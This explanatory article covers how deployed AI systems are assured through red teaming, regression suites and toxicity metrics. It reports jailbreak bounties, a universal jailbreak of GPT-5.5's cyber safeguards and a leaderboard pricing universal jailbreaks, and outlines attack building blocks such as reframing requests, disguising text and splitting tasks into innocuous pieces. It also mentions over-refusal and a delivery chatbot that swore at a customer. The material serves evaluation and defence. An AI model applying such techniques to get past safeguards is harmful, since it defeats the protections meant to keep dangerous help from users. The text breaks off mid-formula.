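# Red teaming, regression testing and toxicity measurement in the assurance of deployed AI

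## What are the three practices, and what is assurance?

Organisations that offer AI systems to the public test them in three main ways. Red teams search for inputs that make a system behave harmfully, including in ways nobody has thought to list. Safety metrics, such as the share of replies that a classifier marks as toxic, estimate how often and how badly the system fails. Regression tests check after each update whether behaviour has got worse. Developers and their customers use the results for assurance, which means using evidence that others can examine to justify their confidence in a stated claim about a system. The systems are mostly large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text in reply to a prompt) and the chatbots, assistants and coding tools that companies build on them.

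### What a deployed system consists of

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models from systems. A model is a program that turns inputs into outputs. A system, the only one of the two that users interact with, combines one or more models with other components so that people can use it.

A customer might ask a parcel company's support chatbot about a late delivery. A filter, which may be a list of rules or a small classifier, checks the message for abuse and attempts at manipulation. The surrounding code (also called a scaffold or harness) then assembles the text for the model: the system prompt, which holds the company's standing instructions ("be polite, discuss only deliveries"), the conversation so far, and passages retrieved from the company's help pages. The model computes a response from that text using its weights, the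 numbers fixed during training. If the response is a tool call, such as a lookup in the tracking database, the code runs it and passes the result back to the model. Another filter checks the draft reply before the customer sees it.

A change to any of these parts is an update and can alter the system's behaviour. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that model suppliers release new versions, product teams edit prompts and retrieval rules, and the documents change, all without a visible edit to the application's own code. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that many applications depend on another firm's model, which that firm may change without notice.

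Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered its default reasoning effort, roughly how long the model works on a problem before answering. Later that month engineers shipped a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn in sessions that had been left idle for over an hour. In April they added a line to the system prompt that capped text between tool calls at 25 words and most final replies at 100. Users complained of worse answers. When engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, they found a 3% drop from the added line on one test. None of the three changes altered the model's weights. The API, through which programmers reach the same models directly, was unaffected, so anyone who tested only the API would presumably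 have found nothing wrong.

Outsiders often learn less than that. In January 2024 the delivery firm DPD's chatbot failed to help Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician. He then asked it for a joke, a poem about its failings and finally swearing, and it produced all three. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* that DPD blamed an error after a system update the day before and switched off the AI element. The company's statement did not identify which part had changed.

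### The practices and their vocabulary

Beauchamp did roughly what a red team does, though nobody had asked him to. **Red teaming** is the search, by people or software, for inputs that make a system behave harmfully. A red teamer at the parcel company might ask the chatbot for a limerick about bad couriers, then for a ruder one, and record the wording that produced an insult. Testers can summarise the results as an **attack success rate**, the share of adversarial attempts that produce a harmful response within a stated number of tries. If 12 of 200 attack prompts work within five tries each, the rate is 6%. **Held-out attacks** are adversarial cases that the team keeps out of training and away from the people fixing the system. If the engineers see only 150 of those 200 prompts, testers can use the other 50 to check whether a repair also works on attacks the engineers have not seen.

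The term "red team" comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop exercise of the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. In Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's formal use of the term to as early as the 1960s. The National Security Agency brought the method into computer security in the 1980s, when independent evaluators began to imitate attackers against classified systems, and AI developers borrowed it from there. Majumdar and colleagues think the method lost some of its scope along the way. They want red teams to challenge a project from its conception, including whether it needs AI at all, whereas most AI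 red teaming attacks an existing model. Even this narrower practice is not well defined. Participants in a December 2024 workshop on AI testing, held by the Georgetown University technology-policy centre CSET, agreed that the field had no best practices for red teaming.

A **toxicity score** is a number, usually from 0 to 1, that a classifier gives a text for rudeness, insult, hate or threat. "Your parcel is late" might score 0.02, and "read the tracking page, you idiot" 0.9. Such scores come from comment moderation. Websites wanted software to pick out abusive comments for their moderators, and researchers trained classifiers on comments that people had labelled. One dataset that Google recommends to developers is an archive of Wikipedia discussion comments, which Jigsaw annotated for obscenity, threats, insults and attacks on identity. Jigsaw is the Google unit that also built the scoring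 service Perspective API. Developers now use the same kind of classifier to score text that a model has written.

A toxicity score describes one text, while a **safety metric** is any summary number for harmful behaviour, such as the share of 5,000 chatbot replies that score above 0.5 for toxicity, or the share that reveal another customer's address. A team also needs to measure **over-refusal**, which means declining or needlessly hedging a harmless request, because a chatbot that declined everything would have an insult rate of zero. For example, a parcel chatbot is over-refusing if it will not explain how to "kill" text notifications. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends, as a general rule, testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not, because testing only one kind leads to optimising for only that kind.

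Every such number depends on a **grader**, the person, classifier or language model that decides whether a response passes. At the parcel company, it might be a second language model with a written rubric for rudeness. Simple code can also be a grader, such as a search for listed swear words. Anthropic describes the trade-offs: code is fast, cheap and repeatable but fails on wording its author did not foresee; a language model handles nuance but can give different verdicts on the same text, and needs checking against human judgement; expert readers set the standard but are slow and expensive.

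A **regression** is a behaviour that was acceptable before an update and is worse after it. To find regressions, a team runs a **regression suite**, a stored set of test cases, on every new version and compares the results with those of the previous version. If last month's chatbot refused to swear when a customer asked and this month's swears, the suite has caught a regression. The **baseline** is the earlier version with its recorded results, say version 7 of the chatbot, which passed 296 of 300 cases. A **release gate** is a rule, fixed in advance, for which results stop an update from shipping. For example, the team might hold back version 8 if more than two of those 296 cases now fail. Zhou warns that without such rules, even well-designed tests may fail to influence practice.

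Software engineers have long used regression testing, which means rerunning existing tests after each edit to check whether new code has broken something that used to work. It works less well for language models because, as Zhou explains, two assumptions of conventional tests don't hold for them: that the same input always gives the same output, and that somebody knows the right answer. A suite for a language model therefore has to check constraints (no insult, correct delivery date, refusal where policy demands one) instead of requiring identical text. One pass also proves less than it would for ordinary software. Anthropic calculates that a system that succeeds on 75% of attempts has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). Changes to instructions need retesting as well as changes to code. In Anthropic's training guide *Continuous evals in CI*, the suite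 runs whenever anyone changes the instruction files that steer a coding agent.

The practices feed one another, since a red team's discovery can become a regression case, but they answer different questions.

| Practice | Question it answers | What it produces | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Can someone make the system behave harmfully, and how? | Working attacks, with the wording and settings needed to repeat them | How often ordinary users will meet the failure; whether other attacks remain unfound |
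| Safety metrics, including toxicity | How often, and how badly, does the system fail on a defined set of inputs? | A rate or average score, tied to those inputs and a grader | The rate on other inputs; failures the grader does not recognise |
| Regression testing | Has behaviour changed since the last version? | A case-by-case comparison with the baseline | Whether the baseline was acceptable; changes that no stored case touches |

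One failure can pass through all three rows. Suppose a red teamer finds that the parcel chatbot insults people when they ask it to play a rude courier, which shows that the failure exists. The team then writes 2,000 role-play requests and gets 40 insulting replies, a rate of 2%. That rate applies only to role-play requests. If such requests make up one conversation in a thousand, they account for only about 2 insults in every 100,000 conversations. A month later, somebody edits the system prompt, and the team reruns the same 2,000 requests and gets 90 insulting replies. If the grader is the same and the increase is too large to be chance, the edit has made the problem worse. The team would not have written the requests without the red teamer's finding, but that finding alone could not have supplied either rate.

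When a red team finds nothing, the result is harder to interpret. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes red teaming as effective at identifying vulnerabilities but says that red teams sometimes miss them. CSET observes that people often take a promise to red-team a model as a guarantee that the model will be safe afterwards, when red teaming only attempts to measure safety.

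### Assurance as claim, evidence and argument

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the term "assurance" to accountancy and defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process or organisation. A company can test for its own purposes and tell no one, but assurance starts when someone else, perhaps a customer or regulator, has to decide whether to believe the company's claims.

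*Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025), an international standard for the vocabulary of assurance, explains assurance in terms of claims and the argument and evidence that support them. In Lee and colleagues' version for AI, a claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, and evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it is the easiest part to leave out.

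Even a modest claim such as "this update is no more likely than the last to insult users" can't be checked until its terms are defined. "This update" has to mean one configuration, with a named model version, system prompt, tools and filters. "Insult" needs a grader and a cut-off, "users" needs a description of the messages they send, and "no more likely" needs a baseline and a margin. A checkable version might be that, on 50,000 messages sampled from last month's conversations, version 8 gives replies with a toxicity score above 0.5 at most 0.05 percentage points more often than version 7 does.

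Suppose the counts are 100 such replies for version 7 (0.2%) and 96 for version 8 (0.192%). At the 95% confidence level, those figures are compatible with a true rise of up to about 0.047 percentage points, which is just inside the margin. These figures are the evidence, but the argument must still show that next month's customers will write much as last month's did, that the classifier recognises the insults people would complain about, and that the tested settings match the ones in service. A critic could accept all the figures and still reject the claim, for instance because the company is about to open in a country whose language the classifier handles badly.

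Showing that version 8 is no worse than version 7 doesn't show that version 7 was acceptable. Version 7 gave about one insulting reply in 500, and a company that wants to defend that rate needs a separate claim with its own support. Lee and colleagues observe that "no worse than baseline" reasoning is common in AI because evaluators often lack a settled right answer to test against, and that the older systems used as baselines never went through formal certification.

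More evidence helps only if it differs from what has already been collected. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper about robots whose advice here applies generally, warns against pooling results without considering what they share. If the parcel company uses the same toxicity classifier to filter replies and to grade them, the grader will miss any insult that the filter missed, so two reassuring results should count as one. The UK government recommends combining several assurance techniques because no single technique is sufficient.

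A larger claim, such as that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of use, needs a **safety case**, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. A claim about insults would be one small branch of that argument. Outsiders are most likely to find the evidence, though not necessarily the argument, in a **system card**, the document that a developer publishes with a model or update to describe its tests and safeguards. Others besides the developer can do the checking, including firms that deploy AI and independent specialists, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Usage of the term "assurance" varies, and Google reserves "assurance evaluation" for standardised tests that a group outside the model's development team runs at milestones. The test data is strictly managed, and the group passes only high-level findings back to the developers.

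Any such claim also holds only for a limited time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that whoever makes a claim should state the conditions under which it holds and the changes that require fresh validation. For the parcel company, those changes would include a new model version from the supplier, an edit to the system prompt, a new tool and a different filter threshold. After any of them, the company has to rerun the comparison before it repeats the claim.

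## What does red teaming find, and what can it prove?

When a red team fails to break a system, how much that proves depends on who was searching, what they could see and how long they tried. A team therefore has to settle those details before testing starts.

### How an exercise runs

Suppose the parcel company gives its chatbot a tool that looks up delivery addresses, and wants to know whether a stranger could use the chatbot to find out where somebody lives.

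The team begins with a **threat model**, a description of the attacker and the harm. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, build one from the criteria for a successful attack, the range of goals attackers have, and the conditions they work under. Here success might mean any reply that contains another customer's address. The goals might range from finding one named person to collecting any address where an expensive parcel is due. The conditions might be access to the public chat window, no inside knowledge and one evening to work. The company would learn little from this exercise about attacks by a dishonest employee who has read the system prompt.

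The company then picks its testers. Professional attackers of language models know which disguises tend to work, while depot staff know what a fraudster sounds like. CSET notes that organisers choose a red team based on how they predict the system might do harm, so even a skilled team can look in the wrong places. Some testers are also hard to find. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) describes qualified people as particularly scarce for Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and the standard sets of attack prompts it lists are all in English.

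Testers' access determines which part of the system they are testing. Through the public chat window, they test the whole system at once and often can't tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked the exchange. With the filters off, they test the model alone. CSET suggests testing versions with and without safeguards side by side, which would show how much the safeguards contribute. The model alone and the full system can give different results. When experts tested OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-5.5 for biological misuse, sustained effort made the model itself fail, but a separate classifier identified the serious cases.

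The team also needs a budget, in attempts, hours or money, and a rule for when to stop. Testers who stop after the first success find one weakness but learn almost nothing about how common it is.

Red teams have to write their grading rules before anyone sees a result. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the rules at Scale AI, which sells red teaming. Graders first score what the user asked for from the prompt alone, because the same prompt looks more malicious when the answer is dangerous than when it is harmless. They then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. They judge the conversation as a whole, since attackers split a job into pieces that each look harmless.

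The two scores together give a severity rating. If the model writes a working scanner for software weaknesses, Scale rates the finding as medium when the user asked to check their own code and as critical when the user named a target. Over-refusal also counts as a failure.

The write-up should let others repeat the attack. It needs the exact configuration, the wording, the severity, and how many attempts failed and how many worked. Somebody then has to take responsibility for each finding, fix it, check that the fix works and keep the case for testing later updates. Majumdar and colleagues warn that without this follow-up the exercise is merely a performance.

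### Experts, crowds and software

Two papers from 2022 show where current methods started. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid crowdworkers to try to get harmful replies from models. They collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, each with four kinds of safety treatment. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other kinds showed no such trend. Perez and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a model instead of crowdworkers to write the test questions. A large chatbot answered them, and a classifier picked out tens of thousands of offensive replies.

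Developers still use crowds, but some now pay for results. In February 2025 Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a demonstration model protected by new classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A **jailbreak** is a technique that gets past a system's safeguards, and Anthropic was looking for a universal one, which works on many different harmful requests. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a nearly universal one. The prizes averaged about $14,000 per winning team, a figure that excludes the unpaid work of the other participants.

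A few experts can find a serious weakness with far less traffic. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's system card, the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that drew forbidden content on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions where the model used tools. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify the final fix because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other external campaigns, but those were different attacks. The institute's test proved that the safeguards had been vulnerable, but nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed that the fix worked.

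Whether experts can break a model is no longer an informative result. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported for the institute that its testers had broken every frontier system they tried, but that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

Automated methods have moved on since Perez and colleagues' design, and many now learn from the target's replies. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trained one fairly small model to pursue attack goals it had not seen before, given only a plain-language description. A known problem with this kind of training is that an attacking model rewarded only for successes may settle on one trick, so a thousand successes may all expose the same weakness. Some developers add a reward for novelty, and *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking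 the variety of attacks alongside their success rate.

In October 2025, *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) reported that researchers considered people indispensable because automated attacks had limited creativity and coverage. A result Anthropic announced in October 2026 makes that view harder to maintain. Anthropic had set out to build a method that would outperform the combined efforts of hundreds of bounty hunters, and it said it had succeeded. It compared its automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September against its classifiers for biological weapons. Across 24 pairings of 8 questions with 3 generations of classifier, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

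The margin is wide enough that scoring quirks are unlikely to explain all of it. Still, Anthropic built the attacker and the classifiers, judged the contest, and hasn't yet published the detailed account it promises. The weeks of bounty time also measure calendar time, not time worked. A more important limitation is that the contest compared the best attack on each question. This shows that the software finds stronger attacks on questions somebody has already chosen, but not that it would have thought of those questions itself. Depot staff or a Yoruba speaker would be useful for that.

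### Why the number of attempts matters

An attack success rate has to come with a number of tries, because an attack that fails once may work the next time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If attempts are independent, an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 99% in 500. Two testers could therefore truthfully report success rates of 1% and 63% for the same attack on the same system, if one measured success per attempt and the other measured success within 100 attempts.

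This makes comparisons easy to get wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a new attack method with a 65% success rate and an older one with 40%. With two independent tries, the older method would reach 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), so almost all of the new method's advantage could come from a second try. They argue that two rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measurement of its quantity. Larger samples don't help if the quantities aren't comparable.

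The same caution applies to low published rates. Oathout and colleagues tested six models with 1,849 single-message prompts for cyber misuse. The worst model, whose weights anyone can download, produced violations on 44% of the prompts, and the best two did so on under 1%. The results show how the models compare on those prompts, but an attacker who can rephrase and try again may succeed far more than 1% of the time.

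The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is rarely true. Harmful requests differ in difficulty. Suppose the average success rate is 1%, but half the requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. After 100 attempts on each, 43% of the requests will have succeeded at least once, not the 63% the formula gives. If one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do, the share stays at 1% however many attempts the testers make. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests while raising the setting that controls how random a model's replies are. The average success rate on a single attempt hardly changed except at the highest settings, but the rates for individual requests became much more varied. Two configurations can therefore have similar success rates after one attempt but different rates after fifty.

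An attacker who reads each refusal and adjusts will probably do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, which raises the overall success rate above what the formula gives. Defenders can lower it by restricting access. OpenAI, for example, may restrict or suspend accounts that reach set levels of cyber risk, so the fiftieth attempt may never happen. It is safer to measure the success rate at several numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100, than to calculate it from the result at just one.

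### What a clean result proves

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if 520 independent attack prompts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174, at 95% confidence. The "rule of three" approximates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials. If the parcel chatbot faced 100,000 such attempts a month, more than 500 could succeed even though all 520 test prompts had failed.

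Whether that is reassuring depends on how rare the failure is. A system that fails on 1% of prompts has only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520, so a clean result is good evidence against a failure rate that high. A system that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would pass 59% of the time. One that fails on one in 100,000 would have a 37% chance of passing even 100,000 prompts. Kaur concludes that prompt sets of ordinary size can settle questions about common failures, but that developers need other kinds of evidence for sufficiently rare catastrophic ones.

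These figures assume independent trials, but red-team prompts often come in families of paraphrases. If each family has 25 members and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4. The 520 prompts are then equivalent to roughly 150 independent prompts, and the bound rises to about 2%.

Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run only one trial. One trial can still be very informative, but how informative depends on how often the campaign would break acceptable systems as well as unsafe ones. Suppose a campaign would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, and the system seemed equally likely to be either beforehand. If the campaign fails, the probability that the system is unsafe drops from 50% to 10%. If the same campaign would also break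 85% of acceptable systems, its failure lowers that probability only to 40%.

The organisers of a red-teaming campaign can't know that it breaks 90% of unsafe systems unless they try it on some. Kaur recommends a positive control, meaning a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur observes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. Without that success rate, readers can't tell whether a red team found nothing because the system was strong or because the experts were weak.

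### Pricing the break-in

If almost every system can be broken with enough effort, it is worth measuring how much effort each one takes. In July 2026 FAR.AI, an independent research non-profit, published a comparison of four developers' flagship models on this measure.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, gathered 67 building blocks of known attacks, such as ways to reframe a request or disguise its text, from papers, code repositories and forums. These combine into more than 100 million variants. The team drew 1,000 at random and had one experienced red teamer assemble another 500. The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber). To save money, the team first tried each variant on 8 requests per domain. Variants that worked on at least half of these went on to 24 new requests,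 and those that passed that round went on to all 72 in the domain. A variant that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Average spend per jailbreak found (random search) | Estimated cost of finding one, median of five domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $164 |
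| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $393 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | more than $14,200 |

The ranking is solid. It held under every cost setting the team tried, and the gap between 385 and zero is too large to be sampling noise. The dollar figures are less certain. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives an average cost of $24 per jailbreak. In the full report, an attacker who needs only one jailbreak would pay $206 if they screen candidates cheaply before confirming them, or $954 if they skip the screening.

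FAR.AI bases its headline claim of a more than hundredfold spread on comparing an average of the first kind ($58) with a lower bound of the second kind ($14,200). On the medians in the table's last column, the gap is at least 87-fold for Grok and at least 36-fold for Gemini. The lower bound also depends on how many variants the team tested. By the rule of three, finding no success in 1,000 random variants is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. If the team had tested ten times as many variants without success, the lower bound would have been about ten times higher.

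The grader probably made the weak models look safer than they are. It counted a reply as harmful only if three automated checks agreed. On 600 human-labelled replies, this method wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. If the misses were spread evenly, a variant would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The miss rate for the strongest models is unknown, because the labelled replies from earlier Claude and GPT models contained no confirmed jailbreaks.

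The expert's variants exploited the same weaknesses as the random ones, but more effectively. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise helped exploit known weaknesses rather than find new kinds. However, the expert had to use the same 67 building blocks, so a different result was very unlikely. The experiment also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies.

That omission may matter. FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak, although the UK institute's experts had broken its cyber safeguards in six hours. OpenAI's later changes may have removed the vulnerability, or the fixed attacks may have been too weak to find it, and the published evidence doesn't show which.

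### Is it security theatre?

Critics have doubted for some time that red teaming deserves the weight developers give it. CSET calls it highly subjective because organisers rely on guesses to choose the testers and what they test for. It describes the results as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions. Feffer and colleagues argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on security theatre, a show of protection that provides little. Majumdar and colleagues, who criticise red teaming's narrow scope, add that most exercises overlook the people, tools and organisation around a model.

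The usual way to reduce subjectivity is to fix the protocol. FAR.AI tested every model with the same requests and the same pool of attacks, which no informal exercise does, and that is enough to support a ranking. The choice of the 67 building blocks, the five domains and the 75% threshold was still a judgement, but it is written down, so others can dispute it. A fixed protocol also creates a new problem, because developers can patch exactly what it contains. FAR.AI already rewrites published attacks for this reason and plans to revise its standard, after which old and new scores will no longer be directly comparable.

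Cost-to-break measures answer the complaint that a list of successful attacks gives no basis for comparison. They work well as relative measures but poorly as absolute ones, as the three prices for one weakness show. They also measure the cost of finding an attack, not how much harm it could do. Timm and colleagues checked whether replies were specific and relevant, but did not directly assess whether the instructions were accurate or how much they would help an attacker.

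Repeated rounds address the snapshot problem, and automation has made them more practical. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes manual exercises as expensive, hard to reproduce and hard to scale across model versions. Automated tests can be rerun after every update, though they cover only the attacks that somebody has automated. When FAR.AI compared Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5, the expert variants' universal jailbreaks in biology fell from 10 to none, while the other four domains stayed about as exposed or got worse. A single round on either version would have missed these changes. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and planned to continue them during deployment. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, that would cost about fifty times FAR.AI's lower bound for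 the same model.

The replies therefore answer the criticism that red teaming can't compare systems or keep up with them, at least for known kinds of attack on a chat model. They answer Majumdar and colleagues' complaint about scope much less well. FAR.AI sent messages straight to each model's API and gave the models no tools, whereas the parcel chatbot's danger comes from its address lookup. A team with the broader remit those critics want would ask why the chatbot needs to see full addresses. Removing that access would protect customers even from attacks no red team has tried.

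## How is toxicity measured?

Measuring how often the parcel chatbot insults customers, rather than just showing that it can, takes six steps. The company first defines the harm, including whether sarcasm or swearing aimed at nobody counts. It then chooses prompts, such as a sample of last month's messages or a set written to provoke rudeness. Because replies vary, it samples several for each prompt. A grader scores each reply, a threshold separates passes from failures, and the company combines thousands of results into one figure. Two teams that make different choices can get very different figures for the same chatbot, even if neither makes a mistake.

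A toxicity test can miss failures simply because of the prompts it uses. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had annotators rate 1,250 prompts, and the replies of two OpenAI models, for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. In 40 cases the reply was more severe than the prompt, and in 32 of those the prompt was harmless. Most of the 32 replies were only mildly harmful, but a test that used only hostile prompts would have missed them all.

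### Perspective API and its score

For years researchers relied on Perspective API, a scoring service that Jigsaw launched in 2017, both to define toxicity and to grade text for it. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models.

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably make someone leave a discussion. The API also offers separate scores for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content. Most later research used only the general toxicity score.

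Perspective's documentation, which a user quotes in a GitHub discussion, describes the score as the probability that a reader would perceive the attribute in the text. On that reading, a score of 0.9 for "read the tracking page, you idiot" means that about nine in ten readers would find it toxic, not that it is three times as toxic as a text that scores 0.3. A mild insult that everybody recognises can therefore score higher than a veiled threat that only its target understands.

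Even reading the scores as probabilities is doubtful. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) accepted this reading in *RealToxicityPrompts* because Jigsaw had calibrated the scores, adjusting them to match observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw calibrated them on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, a proportion found in almost no real traffic.

Suppose 1% of the chatbot's replies are toxic, and that toxic and harmless replies each score much as such texts did in Jigsaw's data. In the balanced dataset, there are nine toxic texts for every harmless one at a score of 0.9. Among the chatbot's replies, harmless texts outnumber toxic ones by 99 to 1, so the odds at that score become 9 to 99, and only about 8% of the replies that receive it are toxic. Of the replies that score 0.5, 1% are toxic. Perspective can still rank replies from less to more toxic, but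 a score of 0.5, the cut-off that many studies use, has no special significance.

### Averages and worst cases

*RealToxicityPrompts* established the usual way to measure a language model's toxicity with Perspective. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 English sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. A model continued each prompt 25 times, with up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time, and Perspective scored every continuation.

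The team summarised the scores in two ways. If N is the number of prompts and t(i, j) is the score of continuation j of prompt i, then

expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ t(i, j)

toxicity probability = (number of prompts i for which maxⱼ t(i, j) ≥ 0.5) / N.

The first formula takes the highest toxicity score among each prompt's 25 continuations and averages these scores across prompts. The second gives the share of prompts that produced at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or above. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual successor, adds a third measure, average toxicity, which is the mean score over all continuations.

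These summaries can point in opposite directions. Suppose the parcel company samples 25 replies to each of three prompts:

| Prompt | Scores of the 25 replies | Mean | Maximum | Any at 0.5 or above? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is my parcel?" | 25 at 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | No |
| "Why are your couriers always late?" | 24 at 0.04, one at 0.64 | 0.064 | 0.64 | Yes |
| "Say what you really think of me" | 23 at 0.05, two at 0.90 | 0.118 | 0.90 | Yes |
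| All three | | 0.067 | 0.52 | 2 of 3 |

An average toxicity of 0.067 looks safe, but an expected maximum of 0.52 and a toxicity probability of 67% look alarming. The share of replies that reached 0.5, which was 3 of 75 (4%), is the closest of these figures to what a customer who asks once would experience. The expected maximum is closer to what someone who keeps asking for a new reply would see. If the company raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the toxicity probability would drop to 33% with the same replies.

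Maximum toxicity scores also rise with the number of samples, just as attack success rates rise with the number of tries. When Gehman and colleagues gave the early model GPT-2 no prompt, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 samples and 0.65 over 100. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* uses 10 samples per prompt, so its maximums aren't comparable with figures based on 25.

The toxicity probability is also easy to misread as the share of continuations that are toxic. For GPT-3, it was 0.50 on non-toxic prompts, but a rate of 2.7% per continuation would produce that figure if every prompt carried the same risk. Prompts differ in risk, so the true average rate was higher than 2.7%, but the published figure doesn't show by how much.

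### Does Perspective measure toxicity?

Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's ratings with their own judgement and reported 88% agreement on 100 human-written texts but only 80% on 100 texts from GPT-2. Perspective was therefore less reliable on the kind of text they needed it to grade. Hartmann and colleagues argue that it was never fit for the central role it came to play.

Their first complaint is that Perspective receives a text on its own, without the speaker, the target or the conversation. If the parcel chatbot quotes an abusive message back to a customer to explain how to report it, the reply contains the same words as the abuse. Perspective tends to mark counterspeech (replies that argue against hate) as hateful, and it misses hate that depends on background knowledge. It also scores only the first 501 characters, so an insult after that point doesn't affect the score.

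The training labels don't match the published definition either. Under the definition, a toxic comment has to be rude or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave. Annotators were told that either condition was enough, so the classifier learned a broader category than the published one. The link between toxicity and leaving is also disputed. In one experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite, removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there.

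Toxicity scores differ systematically between some groups and languages. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google*, an early audit by a non-profit, compared two versions of a sentence agreeing with the previous comment. The version beginning "As a Black woman" scored 32%, and the one beginning "As a French man" scored 3%. Hartmann and colleagues report that the tool disproportionately flags African-American English, and that one abusive word scored 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi. A company that judged its chatbot by these scores might conclude that the Hindi version was far less toxic than the English one. Nobody outside Jigsaw can trace the cause, because Jigsaw did not document who labelled the data.

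Hartmann and colleagues also cite a test of the tool on tweets by members of the US Congress, which human coders had marked as civil or uncivil. The test used the **F1 score**, which combines two rates. **Precision** is the share of flagged texts that really belong to the category, and **recall** is the share of texts in the category that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

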